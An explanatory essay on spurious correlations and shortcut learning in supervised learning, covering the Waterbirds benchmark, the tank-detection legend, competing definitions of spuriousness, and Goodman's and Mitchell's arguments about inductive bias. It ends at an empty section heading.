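# Spurious correlations in supervised learning and the problem of specifying which features a model should use

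## Supervised learning and the features it can exploit

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but that the developers do not want the model to rely on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes the standard example, in which image classifiers recognise cows in pastures but fail on a cow standing on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" so well during training. A model with this fault can pass routine checks and then fail in use.

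### How a model learns from labelled examples

Supervised learning is the usual way to build a model that predicts something from data. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a target, the answer the model should give. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them in a neural network, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match the targets. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write down what the object in the photograph looks like. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) asks readers to imagine a formula for the probability of every possible image labelled "cat". Writing such a formula seems no easier than the original problem of recognising cats.

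A feature is any property of an input that a model can compute and use for prediction, whether or not people have a name for it. In a photo of a bird, the shape of the beak is a feature, and so is the average brightness of the top left corner.

Training needs a measure of error. A loss function gives a number to each pair of prediction and target, small when they agree and larger when they do not. The simplest one scores 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; neural networks usually train on a smoother version, which also penalises a right answer given with little confidence. Write f for the model, x₁ to xₙ for the inputs and y₁ to yₙ for their targets. The average loss over the examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk, is then:

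empirical risk of f = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way of training a model, means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. This average is called the empirical risk. Its formula contains the inputs, outputs and targets, but no term for how the model computes its outputs from the inputs. Two models that give the same outputs on the training examples therefore have the same empirical risk, even if they use entirely different features.

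The designers (the people who choose the task, the data, the kind of model and the training procedure) do not really care about the average over their examples. They care about the risk, meaning the average loss over all the inputs the model might meet, and they cannot compute that. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* splits the problem with an identity that looks too trivial to be useful:

risk = empirical risk + (risk − empirical risk)

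Training reduces the first term. The term in brackets is the generalisation gap, which is large when, for instance, a model has memorised its examples. To estimate the gap, designers shuffle their data before training and set part of it aside as a test set. The model never trains on this set, so memorised answers don't help it there. A summary of *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

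The method assumes that the training examples, test examples and future inputs are all drawn independently from the same distribution. Shuffling guarantees this for the training and test examples, but not for future inputs.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset to study the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs, using a collection that includes an exact outline of every bird, and pasted them onto landscapes from a second collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds appear on land, while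 the rest have the opposite background.

The target is the type of bird. The core features, which the designers intend the model to use, describe the bird's appearance. The designers want the model to ignore the background, a spurious feature that predicts the target in the training data.

A group is all the examples that share one target value and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) lists the number of training images in each group. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land.

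| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

The background rule classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly without using any information about the birds. (Always answering "landbird" would score 76.8 per cent.) Its 240 errors are all the images in the two small groups. A rule like this is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a spurious feature, does well on data like the training data, and fails when the correlation changes. Its accuracy drops to 50 per cent on a dataset in which half the birds of each type appear on the "wrong" background.

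Average accuracy hides this because it weights each group by its size. In the Waterbirds proportions:

average accuracy = 0.730 × (landbirds on land) + 0.038 × (landbirds on water) + 0.012 × (waterbirds on land) + 0.220 × (waterbirds on water)

A model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of zero. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for the loss. ERM minimises the average of the group losses, weighted by group frequency, while the worst-group loss is the largest of them.

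Real networks do better than the background rule, but their average accuracy overstates the improvement. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. After 300 passes through the training data, the network reached 97.3 per cent average accuracy on test images and 60.0 per cent on its worst group. When they stopped after one pass, the figures were 93.8 and 6.7 per cent, close to what the background alone would give. Izmailov and colleagues later measured about 69 per cent on the worst group for ordinary training, so the size of the gap depends on the set-up, but a gap remains.

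The 240 exceptions did not solve the problem, even though a model that relies on the background is penalised in training for misclassifying them. After the long run, the network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but still misclassified two in five test images in its worst group. A network can evidently fit 56 training photographs of waterbirds in forests without learning to recognise waterbirds in new forest photographs.

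### Why an ordinary test set passes the shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues could measure worst-group accuracy well because, contrary to normal practice, they divided each type of bird equally between land and water in the validation set (a second held-out portion, used to tune the training procedure) and in the test set. They point out that they could do this only because they manufactured the images. The validation set holds 133 waterbirds on land among its 1,199 images. A random sample of that size in the training proportions would hold about 14, too few for a reliable estimate. When they report *average* accuracy, they weight the groups by their training proportions, so the 97.3 per cent estimates accuracy on an ordinary test set.

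Ordinarily, the designers shuffle a single set of images, 95 per cent of which pair the bird with its usual background, and set some aside for testing. About 95 per cent of the test images then show the same pairing, so the background rule scores about 95 per cent on them, as it did in training, and its generalisation gap is close to zero. The test would have exposed memorisation, but it does not expose the shortcut. A model that looked only at the bird and misclassified 6 per cent of the images would rank below one that used the background.

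In a smaller example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing on images that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules fit the original data (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on data of the same kind can tell them apart.

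In the stars and moons example, the correlation is perfect, so a random test set contains no exceptions that could expose the rule. A random test set from Waterbirds does contain exceptions, about one image in twenty, and anyone who sorted the model's errors by background would quickly see the pattern. But they would first have to suspect the background and label each image with it, and they couldn't tell from the average score that this was worth doing.

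The held-out test is a sound measure of a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a kind of contract about that performance. The test does not guarantee how well the model will perform for any particular group or on data from other distributions.

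### The network that was supposed to find tanks

People have long used a story about tanks to show that a network can learn a feature other than the intended one. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, as part of an argument about what neural networks lack, the army wants a network that can spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph a wood with tanks in it and the same wood without them. The network learns to separate the two sets and also succeeds on photographs held back from training, but it fails completely on new pictures. Eventually someone notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty wood on a cloudy one, and that the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The held-out photographs came from the same two days, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

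The events in the tank story probably never happened. The essayist Gwern spent years looking for a source and collected the results in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows, the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. They also disagree about whether the researchers noticed within hours or only at a demonstration for the military. In some versions the network fails on the held-out photographs, which would point to memorisation rather than the misleading correlation the story is meant to illustrate. Citations lead back no further than a fairly recent retelling, often the one by Dreyfus. Jeff Kaufman adds in *Detecting Tanks* that even the earliest sources he found call the story a legend or possibly apocryphal, and that nobody from such a project has come forward to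 correct it.

The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the exchange in an email to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which appears under the forum post *machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not report that anyone confirmed this.

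Gwern connects the talk to Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their paper reports no such failure. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports, and a related report from the project describes a preprocessing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. In this reconstruction, the question went unanswered in public, and people retelling the story turned a possible flaw into an actual one. The links between these events are inferred, and Fredkin was writing from memory, but the lack of any primary source for the failure is better established.

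Gwern also thinks the tale exaggerates the danger, partly because modern image networks are usually pretrained on large and varied collections, which should make them less likely to rely on a simple cue like overall brightness. Waterbirds is some evidence that this protection is limited, because the network that Sagawa and colleagues used had that kind of pretraining and still relied on the background. But they planted the correlation themselves, so their results cannot show how often real data contain one as strong.

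Real datasets contain spurious correlations. Gwern reprints an account by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose project trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects. The specimens were stored in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. The insects were photographed in alcohol, where bubbles formed that differed from day to day, so the bubbles were correlated with the class. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that influence the output, showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. Dietterich called this "the oldest mistake in the book" and concluded that one should always randomise, even without knowing what one is controlling for. Researchers have documented comparable faults in models that read chest X-rays, skin lesions and pairs of sentences.

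Dietterich's photographs contained the insects as well as the bubbles, just as every Waterbirds image contains a bird. Why, then, do models learn the bubbles or the lake when the intended features are in the same picture? And does preventing this require a person to name the feature that matters, or can a general method do it instead?

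## What makes a correlation spurious

Bubbles predicted the insect's class in Dietterich's photographs, and a lake background predicts a waterbird, but researchers call both correlations spurious. They give three main reasons: the feature and the target have no causal link, the correlation will not hold elsewhere, or the designers never wanted the model to use it. Often all three apply, which may be why researchers so rarely choose between them in their papers.

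In some ordinary cases, some of the reasons for calling a correlation spurious apply and others do not. One is the lake in Waterbirds. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives another example, a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network relied on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Each hospital places the token slightly differently, so its position indicated the hospital, and hence how common pneumonia was there. A third case is the word "not" in film reviews, which appears more often in negative ones.

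### Causes

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither quantity causes the other, and they go together by chance or because something else causes both. Bell and Wang illustrate this with the moon. Its phase affects both the size of the tides and the brightness of the night, so each gives some information about the other, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter.

The lake is spurious by this definition. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a causal diagram in which the bird's characteristics determine both its habitat and its label, with no arrow between habitat and label. The token is also spurious, because the hospital accounts for both its position and the rate of disease. The word "not" is a legitimate feature, because deleting it from "not good" changes the review's sentiment.

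*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) adds selection as a source of spurious correlations. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. Genre then predicts the score in the dataset, even if horror films are no better than romantic comedies in general.

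The moon example shows the weakness of the causal definition. A model that predicted the tides from the brightness of the night would continue to do fairly well, so a designer who only wants predictions has no reason to object to it. Causes are also hard to establish from labelled examples, because the natural test is to change one thing and see whether the other changes, and a dataset only records what happened.

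Some definitions do not mention causes. *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, calls a feature and a target spuriously correlated whenever the feature changes the probability of the target. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds appear in 23 per cent of all images but in 85 per cent of those with a water background, so the background qualifies. But webbed feet and any other core feature would qualify too. The definition is a reasonable way to collect candidates, which *UNMASK* then tests to find the ones a model relies on, but it cannot distinguish spurious features from core ones.

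The strength of a correlation also doesn't show whether it is spurious. Ye and colleagues' formal definition requires a spurious feature to occur with more than one target. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. In the stars and moons example, position correlated perfectly with the target, so the definition would not count it as spurious, even though position is what misled the network.

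### Correlations that change

Ye and colleagues also explain informally that these correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when the data distribution shifts. Applying this idea involves comparing environments, which are sources of data (such as individual hospitals) that differ in the strength of the correlation. Both the token and the lake are spurious by this standard, since the token's position would mean something else at a fourth hospital and the lake's link to the label would weaken in, say, photographs from zoos.

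This definition reverses the other two verdicts. The link between tides and moonlight is not causal, but it holds every month, so it is not spurious in this sense. The word "not" becomes suspect because the frequency of negation and its correlation with negative reviews vary between collections of text, even though the word's meaning stays the same.

Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the two definitions should usually agree, because a change of setting tends to alter only a few parts of a complex system. For example, how often people write about pizza changes more easily than what "delicious" means, so correlations without a causal basis are more likely to break. This seems right as a tendency, but the moon example is still an exception.

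The larger difficulty is that no correlation survives every conceivable change. Bell and Wang note that if a feature had to work in all possible distributions, every correlation would be spurious. Researchers therefore need to specify which environments count, but they rarely do. Even a "natural" shift might mean photographs from another city or another continent, and a correlation might survive one but not the other.

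Veitch and colleagues avoid the choice of environments by comparing versions of a single input. Let Z be the property that should not matter, such as the background, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

In Waterbirds, this means that the prediction must not change when someone moves the same albatross from a lake background to a forest background. Meeting this condition is not enough to make a model good, since a model that always answers "landbird" also meets it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the answer.

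Outside artificial datasets, we usually can't observe the other version of the input, such as the review that the same customer would have written in a better mood. Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of invariance that can be measured without it. If the target causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion produces the text, then an invariant model's outputs must be statistically independent of Z among examples with the same target. For Waterbirds, the outputs for waterbirds on land should have the same distribution as those for waterbirds on water. But a model can satisfy this and still change its answer for individual birds when the background changes, as long as the changes cancel out. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that no set of such independences guarantees any degree of invariance.

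Invariance can also reduce accuracy in ways the designers did not want. For example, a model might predict how many readers will find a product review helpful, and its designers might decide that the reviewer's sentiment should not matter. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment must ignore whatever sentiment influences, including the extra detail, even if that detail is useful in every environment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant model is the safest choice across environments only under further conditions, chiefly that the part of the input affected by Z, the attribute that should not matter, adds no useful information.

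Their definition also leaves the choice of Z to each analyst. They call it a "problem-specific judgement" and say that whether it is reasonable to use genre to predict sentiment depends on the application.

### What the designers want

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation as spurious if the feature is not among those relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The definition therefore depends on a judgement about what the designers intend. If they wanted to sort the same Waterbirds images by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be the spurious feature.

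Definitions in causal language often depend on the task too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents that learn to use a search engine for factual questions and a programming tool for mathematics. During training, a formatting cue accompanied the factual questions, and the agents later searched the web for a mathematics problem that carried the cue. The paper calls such a feature spurious because it correlates with the label but is "not causally related to the task". A task, however, is what the designers want done rather than a variable in the data.

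Bell and Wang tried to find out what researchers mean in practice. They searched an academic database for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and retrieved 713. From a random sample of 200 they kept 49 relevant papers, added 16 that the literature often cites, and read these 65 closely to work out categories. They then screened the rest and found another 222 relevant papers, for a total of 287. Only 12 of these, or 4 per cent, used a causal definition. The others judged correlations by what Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames:

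- generalisability, in 126 papers: the correlation should hold on unseen data
- relevance, in 104: it should bear on the task
- harmfulness, in 80: it should not do social or ethical damage
- human-likeness, in 53: a person doing the task would use it

One paper can use several frames. The exact counts depend on how Bell and Wang interpreted sentences that were sometimes vague, but their interpretations can't explain such a large shortage of causal definitions.

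The choice of frame matters in practice because, when Bell and Wang apply all four questions to the metal token, each objection leads to a different fix if taken literally.

| Frame | Objection to the token | Repair that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It is not part of the lungs | Mask it in every image |
| Generalisability | Its position means something else at other hospitals | Add hospitals to the training data, and test at a new one |
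| Human-likeness | A doctor would not diagnose from it | Train the model to use the signs that radiologists mark |
| Harmfulness | A wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient | Find out which patients the model fails, and have a doctor check those cases |

These repairs address different problems. Masking the token would satisfy someone who cares about relevance, but the model might still recognise the hospital from the quality of the image. If the model will only serve the same three hospitals, and nothing changes there, the generalisability frame gives no reason to remove the token. A model that uses only medical signs can still miss more cases in one group of patients than in another.

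The frames can also contradict each other. Bell and Wang mention systems that detect abusive posts online. Abuse often targets minorities, so the correlation between abuse and mentions of a minority group generalises. But the correlation is also harmful, because a model that uses it will flag non-abusive posts by and about those groups.

Relevance depends on which labels somebody chose to include, although it sounds like the most objective of the four. For example, one ImageNet photograph shows an angler holding a tench. ImageNet has a label for the fish but none for anglers, so the person counts as background.

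### Features that people cannot perceive

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) uses adversarial examples to raise a problem for human-likeness. Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. In the best-known case, adding a faint pattern to a picture of a panda makes a network classify it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained only on adversarial images also did well on new, ordinary photographs. The patterns therefore carry information about the target, even though they look like noise to people. Researchers had first assumed that the network had learned random quirks of its training images.

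The networks may have found real properties of pandas that human eyes miss, but Buckner argues that the features could instead be artefacts, which are useful for prediction but produced by the way the system processes its input. A lens flare, for example, indicates where the sun is, but it comes from the lens. While living in Germany, Buckner got a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a certain forest in bright sunshine, and at no other time. The shimmering pattern in his vision perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

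Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real patterns in plumage that looks plain to people. So a feature that people cannot perceive is not necessarily an artefact, and a designer who rejects every such feature may throw away good evidence. That would be a serious loss in a field like protein folding, where Buckner suspects that networks succeed partly because they use patterns too complex for people to grasp.

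Buckner suggests three ways to investigate a feature: trace how it arises, check whether different methods also find it, and see whether changing it changes anything in the world. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did something close to the second in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained models in four ways on versions of two image collections that contained only the imperceptible features. On the harder collection, ordinary supervised learning kept 64.5 per cent of the accuracy it reached on natural images, while a method that learns without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, kept only 7.4 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

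This is decent evidence, though not proof, that many of these features are artefacts. Li and colleagues extracted the features from supervised models, which may have favoured supervised learning. A method can also miss something real, as human eyes do with plumage. Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact depends on a purpose. J. J. Abrams, for example, filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares because he wanted them there.

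### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

So far a feature has been either wanted or unwanted. The word "not" fits neither description, since a model should use it but should not call every review that contains it negative. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such features from irrelevant ones with two quantities from the theory of causation:

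- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

In film reviews, the word "Titanic" may predict praise because famous films get good reviews. Replacing it with another title does not change the sentiment, and adding it to a bad review does not make the review good. Its probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are therefore both close to zero, which makes it an irrelevant feature. Removing "not" from "not good" reverses the sentiment, so "not" has a high probability of necessity. But its probability of sufficiency is low, because many favourable reviews also contain it.

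The distinction also applies to images. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a talk on the same work, contrasts the water behind a waterbird, which is irrelevant, with the stripes on a zebra. A model needs the stripes to recognize a zebra, but they are not enough on their own, because pedestrian crossings have them too.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency, which makes both "Titanic" and "not" spurious. They concede that the definition may be too strict, because context can alter the effect of almost anything in language. The division into irrelevant features, such as "Titanic", and necessary features, such as "not", is more useful than the score because a model should treat the two kinds differently. It should be counterfactually invariant to "Titanic", giving the same answer whatever the film is called. Removing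 "not" should often change the answer, so requiring invariance to that word would be a mistake.

One experiment compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one in natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that the researchers added, and the necessary feature was the share of words that the two sentences have in common. For each feature, the researchers balanced the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the label, trained a language model only on examples with the feature, and tested it on examples without it. Accuracy held up for the exclamation marks but dropped sharply for shared words, especially on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first.

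Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups of sentence pairs require different knowledge. When the sentences share many words, it may be enough to know that "whole week" means "entire week", but when they share few, a model may need to know that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the data cannot supply that knowledge. They instead tried erasing each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing shared words lowered accuracy on the task, while erasing the exclamation marks hardly affected it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the exclamation marks were planted and shared words occur naturally, but the results fit the theory.

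### The dispute over single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue more radically, in *Competency Problems*, that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" should not by itself be evidence of sentiment, because it can be negated or used sarcastically, and a competent reader gets the meaning from how the words combine. In their ideal two-label dataset, each label has a probability of one half given any single word.

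Real datasets drift away from this ideal for a simple reason. Suppose that people start from balanced examples but discard a fraction r of those in which "amazing" goes with a negative label. The share of positive examples among those that remain is then

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If examples containing "amazing" are evenly split between positive and negative, and half of the negative ones are discarded, two thirds of those left are positive. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the imbalance in place and makes it easier to detect. When Gardner and colleagues tested a standard collection of sentence pairs, they found significant imbalances for a great many words, even "for" and "to".

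They say that exploiting the word "amazing" makes sense if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, and that the word is a distraction only if the goal is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. This is a large concession, since it makes the same correlation spurious for one project and legitimate for another.

Eisenstein's reply uses the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Gardner and colleagues would treat the two words alike, even though replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment the same and replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers for whom "amazing" is an insult.

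He then uses a toy grammar to show that whether a word predicts the label is separate from whether it affects the label. If the data contain mostly praise for pizza and complaints about sushi, the name of the dish predicts the sentiment without affecting it. A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting it. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of "the food was delicious", "the food was not delicious", "the food was disappointing" and "the food was not disappointing". Neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, because each appears equally often in positive and negative sentences, but removing "not" or replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. Real text is almost never balanced like this, so nearly every word will correlate with the label, and the test that Gardner and colleagues propose will flag harmless words along with harmful ones.

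Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that if context can override a single word, it can also override a pair of words, so the argument against relying on "good" also applies to "very good". Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. They add that some of these correlations are worth having. A system asked who the president of the United States is, with no further context, should name the current one, even though that answer would be wrong if the question were about 2019 or a television series.

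Eisenstein seems to have the stronger argument. Gardner and colleagues offer a good test of whether a dataset requires real understanding, but their proposal is too broad as a definition of spuriousness. Eisenstein acknowledges a drawback of his own alternative, which is that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject. For example, someone has to know that the topic of a review does not determine its sentiment.

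### How much of this is in the data

Bell and Wang's conclusion that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" goes a little too far, because a designer who thinks the token is harmless can be wrong. Whether the token's position predicts pneumonia at a fourth hospital is a matter of fact, and so is whether moving the token changes the model's output.

No dataset contains the purpose that makes these facts important: whether the label stands for the bird or its habitat, which hospitals the model will serve, and which mistakes are tolerable. Once the designers have settled those questions, they can investigate much of the rest. They may not even have to name the unwanted feature. A requirement that the model work at every hospital in the country makes the token an unwanted feature even if nobody on the project has noticed it. But the requirement affects what the model learns only if the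 learner gets some evidence about those other hospitals, and images from the original three do not provide it.

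## Why the training data cannot settle which feature is meant

Suppose the designers want the model to use the bird and not the background. They rely on the labelled examples to convey this to it. The question of whether any number of examples could do so is a version of an older problem in philosophy.

### Grue emeralds and red pixels

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about induction, the practice of drawing general conclusions from observed cases. A thing is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements predict different colours for 2030.

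*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) applies the puzzle to image classifiers. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then tested on a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule outputs x. A rival rule outputs x XOR y ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The two rules agree on every training photograph because y is 0 in all of them. When the pixel is yellow, the rival rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

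As Aaronson and colleagues themselves say, nobody seriously expects a real network to make this mistake. The training data cannot be the reason for that expectation, because both rules fit the data perfectly.

The XOR rule cannot be rejected just for seeming needlessly complicated, because complexity depends, as Goodman argued, on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green afterwards. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", and green would seem contrived to them. Similarly, in the pixel example, if a learner's basic feature is z = x XOR y, then the simple rule is z, and the intended rule becomes z XOR y.

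A preference for simple rules works only if we have already settled which features are basic. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world comes divided into such features, and they prove that rules using few of them carry over to new data if the distribution of the relevant features stays the same. Preferring such rules would exclude the XOR rule without anyone mentioning the pixel. It would help less with Waterbirds, because if "type of bird" and "type of background" are both basic features, a rule that uses only the background is as simple as one that uses only the bird.

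### A learner with no preferences

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without bias could not classify any case it had not already seen. His argument is more general and does not need odd concepts like grue. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote in a survey of how learning systems select their biases. Researchers now often call this inductive bias.

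A toy version of the Waterbirds dataset shows why. Each photograph has two yes-or-no features, webbed feet and a water background, which gives four possible inputs. A rule assigns one of two labels to each input, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. If the training set contains only webbed feet on water, labelled "waterbird", and unwebbed feet on land, labelled "landbird", then four of the 16 rules fit it.

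| Rule | Webbed feet on land | Unwebbed feet on water |
|---|---|---|
| Use the feet | waterbird | landbird |
| Use the background | landbird | waterbird |
| "Waterbird" only for webbed feet on water | landbird | landbird |
| "Waterbird" for webbed feet or water | waterbird | waterbird |

These four rules split evenly in each column, so a learner with no preference among them has no basis for choosing either label. Adding a labeled example settles the label for that input only. If the designers show the learner a web-footed bird on land and label it "waterbird", the first and last rules still fit the data, but they disagree about the one remaining input.

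The tie would also occur with larger numbers. For any rule that fits the training data and any input outside the data, another rule gives that input the opposite label and agrees with the first on every other input. This second rule fits the training data equally well, so the votes for the two labels must be equal. An unbiased learner can therefore only store its examples and look them up.

Most of these rules are silly, and any sensible learner would exclude them, but excluding them is a bias in Mitchell's sense. New photographs almost never match old ones exactly, so any network that beats chance on new photographs already has a bias, whether or not its designers chose it.

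### What counts as the same type

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus made a related argument against neural networks in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), the article in which they told the tank story. They believed that attempts to build intelligence out of explicit rules had failed, and they saw why networks were attractive by comparison. A network's designer picks the features that describe a situation, the training cases and the learning procedure, but does not have to supply a theory of the subject. They still expected the old difficulty about common sense to return in another form.

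On the usual account, a network generalises if it gives the same output to further inputs of the same type. The designer has a definition of "same type" in mind and counts the network a success when its outputs match that definition. Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare this with the "continue the sequence" questions in intelligence tests, which have more than one possible answer. For example, 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the steps grow by two. Most people still share a sense of which answer is reasonable.

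When a network produces something unexpected, its designers will say that it failed to generalise. Dreyfus and Dreyfus reply that one could equally well say that the network had been using a different definition of the type all along, and that the new input exposed the difference. The network in the tank legend generalised very well from some sunny photographs to others. The background rule in Waterbirds also generalises well, since its accuracy hardly changes between training and an ordinary test.

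Dreyfus and Dreyfus also thought that networks would not agree on new cases as experts tend to, even when the experts have learned from different cases in different orders. A network, they argued, has so many adjustable numbers that even tens of thousands of cases do not determine their values. Two networks that started from different values, encoded the inputs differently or followed different training procedures could agree on every training case and differ "completely" on new ones. If no two networks generalise similarly, there is little reason to trust any one of them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus added that the few reported successes came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on some additional test cases.

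Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network will generalise in ways people find fitting only if it resembles the human brain in its size, structure, starting connections and even its "socialization". Their argument does not support a conclusion this strong. A network needs a bias that agrees with ours on the inputs it will meet, but that bias could arise for reasons unrelated to brains. Extra data can also remove a particular ambiguity. In the tank story, photographs of tanks on a cloudy day would have separated the tanks from the weather. The prediction about agreement has proved more accurate, although "completely" was too strong.

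Dreyfus and Dreyfus proposed teaching a network the concepts of its subject before training it on large numbers of cases. They rejected storing cases and copying the response to the most similar one, partly because someone would have to define "similar". They looked instead at how people acquire a skill. A beginner at chess follows explicit rules about control of the centre and the value of the pieces. With experience, the player starts to see things like a weakness on the king's side, and eventually a master simply sees the right move. Dreyfus and Dreyfus believed that the early rules still influence experts who have stopped using them. In their view, students who learn the same theory form similar connections in their brains, and later experience changes these in different ways, but rarely enough to produce totally different responses.

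Dreyfus and Dreyfus acknowledged that nobody knew how neurons support conceptual thought, and they dismissed existing models that assigned one artificial neuron to each concept. Most useful concepts also have no strict definition. A chess player probably learns what a weakness on the king's side is by seeing many instances in different positions, so the designer would first have to model how concepts emerge from experience. But a network that learns its concepts from instances could also form the wrong ones, which is the original problem again. Dreyfus and Dreyfus claimed only that the approach might produce expertise in isolated domains such as chess.

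### Eight patients, many diagnoses

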